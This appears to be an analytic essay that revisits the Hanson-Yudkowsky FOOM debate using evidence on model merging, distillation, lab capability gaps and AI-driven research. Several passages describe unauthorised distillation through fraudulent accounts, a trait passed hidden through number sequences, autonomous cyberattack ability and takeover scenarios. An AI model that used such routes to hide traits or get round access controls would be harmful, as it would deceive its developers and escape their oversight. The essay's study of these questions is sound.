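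He didn't think a common design would solve the problem. In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined two AIs that run the same source code and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, after which "their thoughts are effectively written in a different language". They could match up that one concept by looking at an apple together, and slowly build a shared vocabulary this way, but someone would have to design a language for the purpose. He suspected that sharing would get harder before it got easier as AIs became more sophisticated. Cheap computing would also make it simpler to give each AI the raw data and let it learn for itself.

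Improvements to an AI's code would be hard to share for the same reason. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI that ran on different code. He thought general algorithms would be easier to transfer, though few had ever come into wide use. An AI that could understand and install such an algorithm could also do AI theory, and he expected the foom to start at about that point. He made exceptions for AIs that people had deliberately built to trade within one family of code, and for superintelligences in the long run. Otherwise, he said, Hanson had to show why the future would be different.

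Hanson tried to do so three days later, in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every technology starts out in "a dizzying variety of styles" and then settles on a design that later seems obvious. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, for example, were once serious options. As people learn what works, they adopt the popular approaches, which become more useful as more people use them, and those who stick with odd standards are marginalized. He thought the variety at AI conferences showed only that visionaries go their own way, and that commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share code. He concluded that people who start from scratch alone rarely beat groups that build on each other's work.

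Hanson was right that AI designs would converge. By 2023 most AI research used neural networks, and much of it used the Transformer, for images and speech as well as text. Open-weight models from rival companies differ in size, vocabulary and other details, but the same free software can run most of them. Hanson predicted this from the general history of technology, without knowing which design would become standard. But a standard design doesn't answer the question about the apple, because Yudkowsky's two AIs already had the same code.

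### Copying and adapting

Much of the later argument comes from using the word "sharing" for five different things.

| Kind of sharing | What passes from one side to the other | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model | The whole file of weights | The file, and chips to run it on |
| Adapting a model | The weights, which the receiver then trains further | The file, and some new examples |
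| Averaging two models | Two sets of weights, combined number by number | Models with the same design and, usually, the same starting point |
| Distillation | One model's answers | Permission to ask questions, or a way round the lack of it |
| Publishing a method | A description, often with code | People who can rebuild it |

The simplest way for one AI to use what another has learned is to be a copy of it. A human expert takes decades to train and can't be duplicated, but a company can start ten thousand copies of a model, each with everything the original learned. Copies can also share what they learn later. When a company trains a large model, many copies each work through different examples and calculate how the weights should change. The software averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so they all benefit from examples that only one has seen. This works because the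 copies start with identical weights. Two AIs looking at an apple could easily share the concept if they were copies that learned in this way.

Neither man would have been surprised by this, since Hanson's world of ems depends on copying minds. Copying mostly helps the model's owner, so on its own it does little to spread gains around the world. It favours a global takeoff only when the owner publishes the model file or somebody steals it.

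Once outsiders have the weights, they can adapt them. One popular method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each large table of them:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is a table of, say, 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds nearly 17 million numbers. *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A hospital or a law firm can cheaply train a correction of this size to adapt a model to its forms and habits. The correction is nearly useless on any other model, because it adjusts the particular weights in *W*. If the firm switches to another company's model, it has to train a new correction.

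Developers can also adapt a language model to accept pictures. They can take a separate network that turns images into lists of numbers and train a small layer to convert those lists into a form the language model can use. 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites this as an example of how easily content now moves between systems. It is a good example because the two networks learned from different kinds of data, although somebody has to train the connecting layer for each pair.

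Businesses adapt each other's models too. In 2025 Nvidia released several models it made by altering Meta's open-weight Llama models and training them further. This is close to Hanson's description of one firm taking another's accumulated content and adding to it.

### Averaging two models

Averaging sounds the most like joining two minds. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models with the same design, the merged model has the weights

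θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at one half, each weight in the new model is halfway between the two old ones. It is surprising that this ever produces anything useful, and for two models trained separately it usually doesn't.

A small example shows why. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which turns negative sums into zero. In network A, the first unit multiplies the input by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and the network adds their outputs. For an input of 5 the units give 5 and 0, and for −5 they give 0 and 5, so the network outputs the input without its sign. Network B does the same thing with the two units in the opposite order. If someone averages the two networks, each unit multiplies its input by 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0, even though the original networks gave the same answer as each other for every input.

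Real networks have this problem on an enormous scale. The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect what the network does, and the number of possible orders for a layer of 4,096 units has about 13,000 digits. Two networks trained from different random weights will practically never end up with the same order.

The usual solution is to give both models a common ancestor. If a developer starts with the weights θ₀ and trains one copy on code and another on mathematics, the two new models are θ₀ + τ_A and θ₀ + τ_B, where each τ is the change that training made. The units still play roughly the same roles in both, so a developer can add some of each change to the original:

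θ = θ₀ + *a*τ_A + *b*τ_B

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much of each change to keep. The merged model can often write code and do mathematics, usually a little less well than the two specialists. The Canadian company Cohere used this approach for its Command A model in 2025, training separate versions for code, mathematics, safety and other purposes, then merging their weights. This lets groups of engineers work in parallel and combine their results, much as programmers do with ordinary software.

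Researchers have had some success merging networks that have no common ancestor. In 2022 a group at the University of Washington found ways to reorder the units in one image-recognition network to match those of another before averaging their weights. In 2025 researchers did something similar with separately trained Transformers, including small versions of GPT-2, by allowing more general rearrangements than reordering. The merged models lost little or no performance. But while this shows that people can find a common format for two small networks, the originals had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so it remains unshown that people can combine networks that have learned different things. Nobody has made a better model by averaging the weights of, say, leading models from OpenAI and Google, which don't have the same number of weights.

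Yudkowsky's apple argument holds up well. He said that two minds with the same source code would still find it hard to trade raw content, and two networks with the same design but different starting weights do have that problem.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation avoids the problem by ignoring the weights. A company that distils one of its own models can use the probability *p*ᵢ that the large model gives to each possible next word. It trains the small model to give similar probabilities *q*ᵢ, by making this quantity as small as possible:

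*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

If the large model gives "cold" a 60% chance of coming next and "iced" 30%, the small one learns both probabilities, and so learns more from each example than it would from a single correct word. A rival usually can't see these probabilities, so it has to collect the large model's written answers and train on those. This is less efficient, but it allows the two models to differ in size, vocabulary and design.

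DeepSeek's work on its R1 model, published in January 2025, suggests how much can pass this way. The company collected about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions written by its own models, and used them to train weaker open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. An Alibaba model with 32 billion weights then solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest at the first attempt. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size with reinforcement learning, so that it had to discover good reasoning for itself, the model solved 47%.

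Rivals also do this without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting abilities from its Claude models. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the other models improved. Still, the number of exchanges is about twenty times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, so it was large enough to matter.

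The practice seems to be widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones. Reuters points out that this could weaken American limits on chip sales, because developers can build on abilities that others have already paid to produce.

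Yudkowsky didn't foresee this route. He thought it would take immense work just to set up a language in which two different AIs could tell each other facts. Language models already share English, because they all learned from human writing. It is good enough to pass on facts, explanations and long chains of reasoning, though it is an inefficient way to move the contents of a network.

Distillation has limits that matter for takeoff. The weaker model learns from the stronger one, so distillation mainly helps followers catch up. The leader can also make it harder, as OpenAI has done since 2024 by showing users only summaries of its reasoning models' step-by-step working, partly to keep competitors from training on it. Rivals also can't collect answers from a model that its owner keeps for internal use, so a firm like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, which keeps its main improvements to itself,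 would give them very little to distil.

### People carry the methods

Published methods spread most widely. Late in 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan described Muon, a new way of calculating how much to change each weight during training. Moonshot adapted it to very large models and used it for Kimi K2 in July 2025, along with a layout much like DeepSeek-V3's. Another Chinese company, Zhipu, used Muon in a model it released the same month. Engineers at these companies read about an idea, tested it and rebuilt it without needing another company's weights. This was easy because everybody was already using Transformers.

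In the audit, 1a3orn treats improvements of this kind separately from learned content and considers Hanson's position on them "entirely correct". A real improvement to the Transformer would help with speech, text and images. 1a3orn adds that many people who worry about AI safety want to keep research secret because each result builds so readily on others.

One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* suspected that this misreads Yudkowsky. He was writing about AIs that change their own code, and had said that abstract insights would be easier to trade than other changes. By 2013 he had also relaxed his view somewhat, noting that chess programs had gained from shared techniques. This only partly defends him, because he gave little weight to human researchers. He argued that AIs would have trouble passing improvements to each other until they understood AI theory, but the researchers around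 them already understood it, read each other's papers and changed jobs.

Hanson's advantage here depends on those people continuing to matter. If an AI made thousands of changes to its own training in a week and left no readable account of them, outsiders would have much less to copy. The largest American companies have already become more secretive. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, its design and how the company had trained it.

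### What the audit's critics said

1a3orn called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AIs could exchange what they had learned, but admitted that AIs weren't yet doing this themselves. In 2023 people did it by reusing networks, connecting them and averaging their weights. The verdict was one of the most disputed in the audit, and several commenters would have given the point to Yudkowsky.

One commenter argued that developers mostly retrain AI systems from scratch "without reusing anything". If learned content were as easy to pass on as Hanson thought, companies should keep adding to their existing models, as they do with ordinary software. Instead they spend heavily on a model and soon replace it with one trained from random weights. The commenter thought this was about what one would expect on Yudkowsky's view and very surprising on Hanson's.

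This is a good objection, and OpenAI's experience with Dota 2 supports it, since the team got a better player by training from scratch. A new model often has a different size and vocabulary, so there is no simple way to fit the old weights into it. They can also carry the effects of earlier mistakes.

Developers have since come to reuse more. DeepSeek trained the base of its V3 model in 2024 and built R1 and several later models on it over the following year. For V3.1, in August 2025, it continued training that base on another 840 billion tokens of text, under 6% of the original 14.8 trillion. When a company trains a new model from scratch, it keeps the program code, the cleaned-up data and its knowledge of which settings work. It may also use the old model to write or select text for the new one. So even when developers discard the weights, they keep much of what went into them, which is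 a weaker kind of accumulation than Hanson had in mind.

Another commenter said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible", except by training one on the other's outputs. A third proposed a test: training one Transformer on text that mentions fact X but not fact Y, and another on text that mentions Y but not X, then trying to give both models both facts. This is easy if each fact fits in a sentence, because one model can write it down and the other can read it. AI agents now do this routinely when they leave notes for one another. It is much harder if X is a skill that took millions of examples to learn, because nobody can find the part of the first network that holds the skill and transfer it to the second.

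One useful reply was that averaging works for language models as well as image generators, provided they share their starting weights and the early part of their training. The commenter who had thought such exchanges nearly impossible correctly answered that this condition rules out most pairs of large language models. Another useful reply was that most models learn from nearly the same text, so joining them may gain little. On that view, companies combine language models with vision models because each has something the other lacks. The person who said this also expected that it would become possible to train one model on code and another on ordinary text, then join them.

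That forecast has come partly true. In 2024 Google researchers connected a general language model to a smaller one specialised in code, adding new layers that let the general model use the smaller one's internal numbers. The pair was much better at programming than the general model alone. In 2025 another group trained a converter that passes one language model's working memory of a text directly to a different model. The second model then answered questions faster and a little more accurately than when the first sent it a written message. But both methods link models without merging them, so both models have to keep running, and each new pair needs its own training.

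### Similar concepts in different networks

Researchers can now test the apple argument more directly. A network represents each word, sentence or picture as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. If two networks have formed similar concepts, things that are close together in one network's space should also be close together in the other's, even though the numbers are completely different.

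In 2024 a group at MIT argued that networks are converging in this sense as they improve. They compared which items each network places near one another, and found that better language models' placements more closely matched those of vision models, which had learned from pictures. The match was still weak, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In 2025, researchers at Cornell took pairs of networks that turn text into lists of numbers for search engines, and trained a translator between them without showing it the same text in both forms. The translator had to rely on the overall shape that each network's lists form when treated as points in space. In the best case, the translated lists had a similarity of 0.92 to the real ones, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Yudkowsky had supposed that two AIs would need to look at the same apple to find a concept in common. These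 networks' concepts lined up well enough to translate without any such shared example, probably because both networks had learned from the same broad body of human writing.

Another experiment from 2025 points the other way. A team that included researchers at Anthropic instructed a model to love owls, then had it write long lists of numbers with no mention of animals. They trained a second copy of the original model on these numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The numbers contained a trace of the preference that no person could see. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different families, which is very much what Yudkowsky had described.

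### Which predictions came true

Hanson was right that designs would converge, that developers would build on each other's models and methods, and that much learned ability would pass between competitors. These kinds of sharing matter most for takeoff because they happen between companies. So 1a3orn's ruling seems right overall, though "clear winner" is too strong for the narrower claim about learned content.

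Yudkowsky was right that two separately trained minds can't simply combine what they have learned, even when they have the same design. He was wrong to expect that this would keep gains with the developer who made them, since others can benefit through text, published research and open weights. The most exact kinds of sharing still work best within one family of models. A company with a single base model can copy it without limit, merge its specialised versions and average what thousands of copies have learned, while a competitor without the weights has to learn from the model's answers and from papers.

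Yudkowsky also argued that even if he was wrong and AIs could trade every kind of improvement, people would gain nothing directly. Humanity would be "like a country that no one can invest in", he wrote, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

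## Whether one project would leave the rest far behind

If one company's gains spread quickly to its rivals through text, published research and open weights, no company should get very far ahead. Outsiders can now check this, because several companies sell general-purpose models, many others publish theirs, and independent groups test most of them.

### One basement against all the others

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky expected change to come from somebody building the first prototype that really worked, rather than from a large industry gradually getting better as improvements leaked out of many organizations. He thought the problem needed bright researchers who weren't pressed for a progress report every two years, and that governments couldn't solve it by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it. To explain how such a team might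 get ahead, he said his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped that everyone else would publish theirs.

Hanson expected a program that could do nearly all the mental work in an economy to come from many teams in many firms, with a lot of sharing between them. He argued on Overcoming Bias that a firm can do well with a secretive team working on one product, but that a nation would badly hurt itself by refusing to share innovations with others. At Jane Street he pointed out that lots of people have computers in their basements. Hanson and Yudkowsky record him saying that a machine that took over the world would have to beat all the other machines too, each running the best software its owner could get.

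The industry that developed fits neither description very well. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, there are four substantial providers of closed models and many more of open-weight ones. The big providers each train a general model largely in-house and rent it to anyone who will pay. Nobody builds a leading model by buying its memory from one supplier and its reasoning from another, as Hanson's talk of traded parts might have suggested. The companies do buy chips, electricity and data-centre space from many others. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent it computing power, while selling models of their own. In 2008 Hanson listed such stakes among the things that keep gaps small.

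Small groups have mattered, though not in the way Yudkowsky expected. Eight people at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Google let them publish it, OpenAI used the Transformer to build GPT-3, and all eight eventually left Google. By 2023, OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 had several hundred names. A local takeoff today would probably have to start inside a company with thousands of employees and an enormous number of chips.

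This counts against Yudkowsky's forecast, but less against his reason for expecting a big lead. He thought one project would cross a threshold and have a mind it could keep improving, while everyone else still relied on human brains, which nobody can redesign. A giant company could cross that threshold alone, just as a small team could. He also treated whether such a powerful program is possible as a separate question from whether one owner would have it first. The second question depends on how close the runners-up are.

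### DeepMind's lead in Go

Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Hanson in October 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. As he understood Hanson, no single laboratory would pull far ahead, because using AI in any field would take many components, which companies across the market would develop and sell to each other. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than such a system. In the MIRI post, he suggested that nobody else could readily build one either because Google had special chips that weren't generally available or because DeepMind's staff had a rare ability to make known ideas work. He added that in about two years Go programs had gone from having no real chance against professionals to being far stronger than any human, without any AI improving itself.

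Hanson had already answered a similar argument about an earlier Go program. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that most gains come from many small innovations, though a single one can sometimes make a big difference to one product, and that a Go program is about as narrow as most software products. To change his mind, somebody would have to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI had unusually large, general innovations. One could then use the data to estimate the chance that a single small team would end up with most of the world's AI power.

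What happened next in Go mostly supports Hanson. DeepMind published its method but did not release the program. Within seven months Facebook had released ELF OpenGo, which used much the same method and had won all 14 of its games against top professionals. Volunteers were training another version, Leela Zero, on their home computers. In 2019 David Wu, a programmer at Jane Street, overtook Facebook's program with KataGo, which he trained in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Other people could evidently acquire the hardware and the expertise, but they had DeepMind's detailed paper to work from and would presumably have taken longer without it.

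### How close the leading companies are

In *Foom Update*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson granted that newer, much broader AI systems did impressively well on a wide range of tasks, but noted that the best ones weren't much better than the second and third best. He considered this only weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly better than the rest, because he still thought general AI was a long way off.

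Epoch AI's Capabilities Index now allows a more exact comparison. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it combines many tests into one scale. The basic formula is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. If *C* equals *D*, the model should get half the marks. Epoch AI's researchers find the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores, which lets them compare models that were given different tests. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150.

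In late October 2026 the three leading companies were almost level. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The best score usually rises by 14 points a year, so Google was about eleven weeks behind. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, a little over four months of usual progress ahead of OpenAI's best score at the time.

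Differences this small can still be real. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate only a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, but a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower.

The lead also changes hands. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google narrowly led in February and OpenAI led in March and April. By November, Anthropic led. If being ahead made a company much more likely to stay ahead, as Yudkowsky expected with self-improving AI, the same company should keep leading. So far none has, although people still direct much of the research at all three.

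### Counting how far behind the followers are

A follower's lag is usually measured as the time since the leaders were at its level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) counts the days between the first public release of a closed model with an equal or better score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, which was Kimi's lag at release. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

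The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops suddenly, so figures from release days make the followers look closer than they usually are. Measuring the lag backward also leaves out the leader's progress since it reached the score the followers now match. Fable 5.2 had a score of 368 on 3 December, and open-weight models may take much more or much less than 93 days to reach that score.

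In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. Based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, scaling01 estimated that they would take eleven months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. The trends for the fastest-improving Chinese companies suggested a little under nine months. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, may have beaten those forecasts. By November it had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 thought Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview. If the two indexes agree, the wait was about seven months.

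Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leaders by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of eight index points. The leaders gain 14 points a year, so they take nearly seven months to gain eight points, and the same index can therefore yield two quite different estimates of the lag. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

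The choice of tests matters at least as much. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's older Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is particularly good at programming. Developers can also train models to do well on popular public tests, so *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are private. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used its own set of benchmarks to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity.

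| Source | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
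| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity benchmarks | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own set | About 8 months |

The three figures for Kimi K3 describe the same model in the same month. The longer estimates seem more relevant to takeoff because they come from private tests, which companies can't prepare for, but even these are under a year.

Popular indexes can also give a false impression that the gap is closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on the Intelligence Index falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a similar trend line to a gap of zero on the date in the title. But on 18 separate benchmarks, the lag had stayed at just under five months. Raschka measured the gap on the predicted date, and it was 93 days.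 The indexes mislead partly because no model can score more than 100%, so followers gain on the leaders whenever a test becomes too easy. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by using different tests for each period.

Benchmarks also don't measure how much work a company's models can do in total. A company that can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model can do much more work than its rival. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders with so much less hardware, which is quite strong evidence for Hanson, even if distillation explains part of it. But the Jane Street motion was about shares of the world, and a country with seven times the computing power can do a much larger share of the AI work without a better model.

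### Models that outsiders can't test

All these lags are measured by what companies announce or release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. It relies on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer think the strongest models can be released safely, and some are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

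The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some of what these models can do is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. So there are clearly unreleased models that are very strong, at least in mathematics.

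Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how much a hidden model can add to the lag. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave it only to selected organizations that defend software against attack. Ordinary customers had to wait until 9 June for Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 when its weights came out on 1 December. Counting from 24 February, the lag was 280 days, or over nine months. This probably overstates the lag, because employees may not have had the finished version in February, and Amazon's engineers must have had Ergo before the public did.

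Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because it could build complete cyberattacks without human help, but that ability didn't stay rare for long. By September the Chinese company Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it was also good at building such attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI's researchers found something similar when GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind, as Mantell and Stewart give it 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models of October.

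Zhipu may have had an easier time because other strong models were still on the market despite Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same April, scored 162 on that index. A company that withholds its best model gives its followers less to learn from only if its closest competitors withhold theirs too. If Anthropic and OpenAI both start keeping their strongest models internal, the public lag could become a much worse guide to the real lag.

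Even then, two companies would have hidden models. They could move well ahead of everyone else while staying close to each other, a result between one system outdoing the world and a whole economy advancing together. Nobody has published a comparison of their internal models, so it isn't clear how close they are now.

### What a six-month lag is worth

A lag in months doesn't say how much better the leader is. If leader and follower improve at the same steady rate, and the follower is simply some months behind, then

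leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the follower is six months behind. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is about 1.19 times as capable (2^(6/24)), a gap the follower might make up for by charging less. If ability doubles every four months, the leader is about 2.8 times as capable (2^(6/4)).

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag |
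|---|---|
| Two years | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 2.8 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | 67 million times |

This doesn't mean much unless "ability" can be measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures it by how long a task takes a human, using tasks that a model completes half the time. It estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, which makes the closed models' tasks 1.74 times as long. If a closed model could manage a twelve-hour task, its open competitor could therefore manage one of about seven hours. That lead is worth paying for, but it is far smaller than the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

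Hanson has been right so far about the gap between the leader and its followers, at least as far as outsiders can measure it. But he thought the next jump in growth could make the economy double every week to a month. At that speed, the lags of 2026 would give the leader an overwhelming lead. The takeoff would therefore be global, as he expected, only if followers caught up much faster as growth sped up.

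Followers might keep up if AI sped up research, because their own AI could read papers, run experiments and write code, which would speed up copying too. But a company short of chips would still have to wait for more to be made, and large data centres take about two years to build. Past releases don't clearly show the lag growing or shrinking. Raschka puts it at 71 days at release for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If ability doubled every month, followers would have to cut the lag to about 30 days to stay at least half as capable as the leader.

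## Whether AI would rapidly improve itself

Ability could start doubling every month only if research became much faster than it is now. Yudkowsky expected recursive self-improvement to make it that fast, because an AI would improve the process that makes AI better, and each gain would speed up the next. This was his main argument for foom. In 2008 he wrote that whatever had improved minds so far had worked on them from outside. Evolution shaped the human brain, but brains didn't change how evolution works. People used their brains to improve their tools and methods, while the brain itself stayed much the same. An AI that could rewrite its own way of thinking, including the part that does the rewriting, would have no such fixed part to hold it back.

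A loop like this can also stall. A compiler turns code into a program that a machine can run, and a good one can make itself faster by compiling its own code. But a second round produces the same program, because the compiler has become no better at finding improvements. Eurisko, Lenat's program that changed some of its own rules, stalled too. Yudkowsky thought a mind that understood AI would be different, since each gain could help it find the next one. He expected such a mind either to run out of improvements soon or to improve explosively. Steady growth would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft takeoff keyhole".

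Hanson thought economies already had this kind of self-improvement loop. They have always used what they produce to get better at producing, and they have still grown steadily for long periods.

### Ability rose without it

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that abilities had started "scaling a whole lot without self-improvement", and called this the kind of weird surprise the future produces. He could now imagine people reaching human-level AI or somewhat beyond by making systems bigger, without the tricks he had told Hanson would be necessary. He also found it more plausible that the world would have interesting AI, short of superintelligence, for a while before a foom began.

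Hanson drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. In the 2022 "Foom Update" on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that recent systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". He added that developers had kept these systems' values simple and separate from everything else, whereas in the foom scenario as he described it, an AI's values change unpredictably while it improves itself. He concluded that foom still looked unlikely and that recent events hadn't made it seem more likely.

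Hanson was right that these systems didn't look like the 2008 scenario, in which a small program gets most of its ability by rewriting itself. People made nearly all the improvements up to 2022. But the systems couldn't yet do AI research, so both men should have expected no self-improvement at that stage. Its absence was evidence that AI can become powerful without self-improvement, but much weaker evidence about what happens once AI is good at research.

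Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in September 2021, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. They separated a "slide", in which ability rises quickly because people add computing power, from the "edge" beyond which an AI can keep improving by itself. Yudkowsky was confident only that there was an edge. He thought that someone as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to his own source code and the ability to run experiments on copies of himself, could very likely become superintelligent. He was less sure about anything below that level. This claim is more careful than the one he made in 2008, but it is harder to test because progress on the slide, however great, isn't evidence against it.

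Hanson's observation is now out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI in May 2026 that most of the people he met at leading AI companies coded entirely through AI systems, and increasingly used them to write tests and check the code as well. He concluded that AI could automate a major part of AI research. A model writes training code, prepares data and analyses experiments, and the company then trains a new model. The existing model still doesn't edit its own weights. Each round takes months and depends on the company's staff and limited number of chips. A reader responding to Hanson's 2022 post had suggested the name "human-assisted FOOM" for something like this.

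### Gradual or sudden

Paul Christiano had expected self-improvement to begin in this way, as he explained in a 2022 exchange with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Improving AI is one of many jobs that people do, and Christiano saw no reason why AI should be unusually good at it. He guessed that AI would surpass people at between 15% and 60% of other tasks first. He expected AI to take over some parts of research while people still added value in the rest, so the pace would rise over several years. Firms would be able to copy these improvements as they copy other research.

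He contrasted this with the chain reaction that Yudkowsky had described. Suppose each improvement makes *k* further improvements possible, on average. One improvement then leads to

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

in total. If *k* is 0.9, the sum is ten and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, it never stops. Yudkowsky's argument seemed to Christiano to depend on a single innovation pushing *k* past one while people were still doing most of the research. Christiano thought *k* might already be above one long before takeoff. The number counts improvements but not how long they take, so a loop can sustain itself and still be slow.

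Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of this argument in September 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly intelligent one, but not that the worse one would have nearly as much effect on the world. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could, and it produced hardly any power. Similarly, he argued, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He added that people have no experience of self-improvement to reason from, because they can't read their own source code or try out changes on copies of themselves.

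Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by saying that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies work directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still produced a small change in design that brought many new abilities at once, so such changes must exist. His reply is a good reason to think a jump is possible, but it doesn't show that developers will come to one before gradual progress has taken them most of the way.

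The economic forecasts are hard to compare. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, so ordinary growth before then is not evidence against his view.

Soares conceded more, saying that his expectation of a sudden jump wasn't really based on self-improvement, and that he or Yudkowsky had probably confused the threshold for self-improvement with others, such as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. He also said that self-improvement would be easier to start in a cleanly designed mind than in a "huge opaque model", which was what developers were building.

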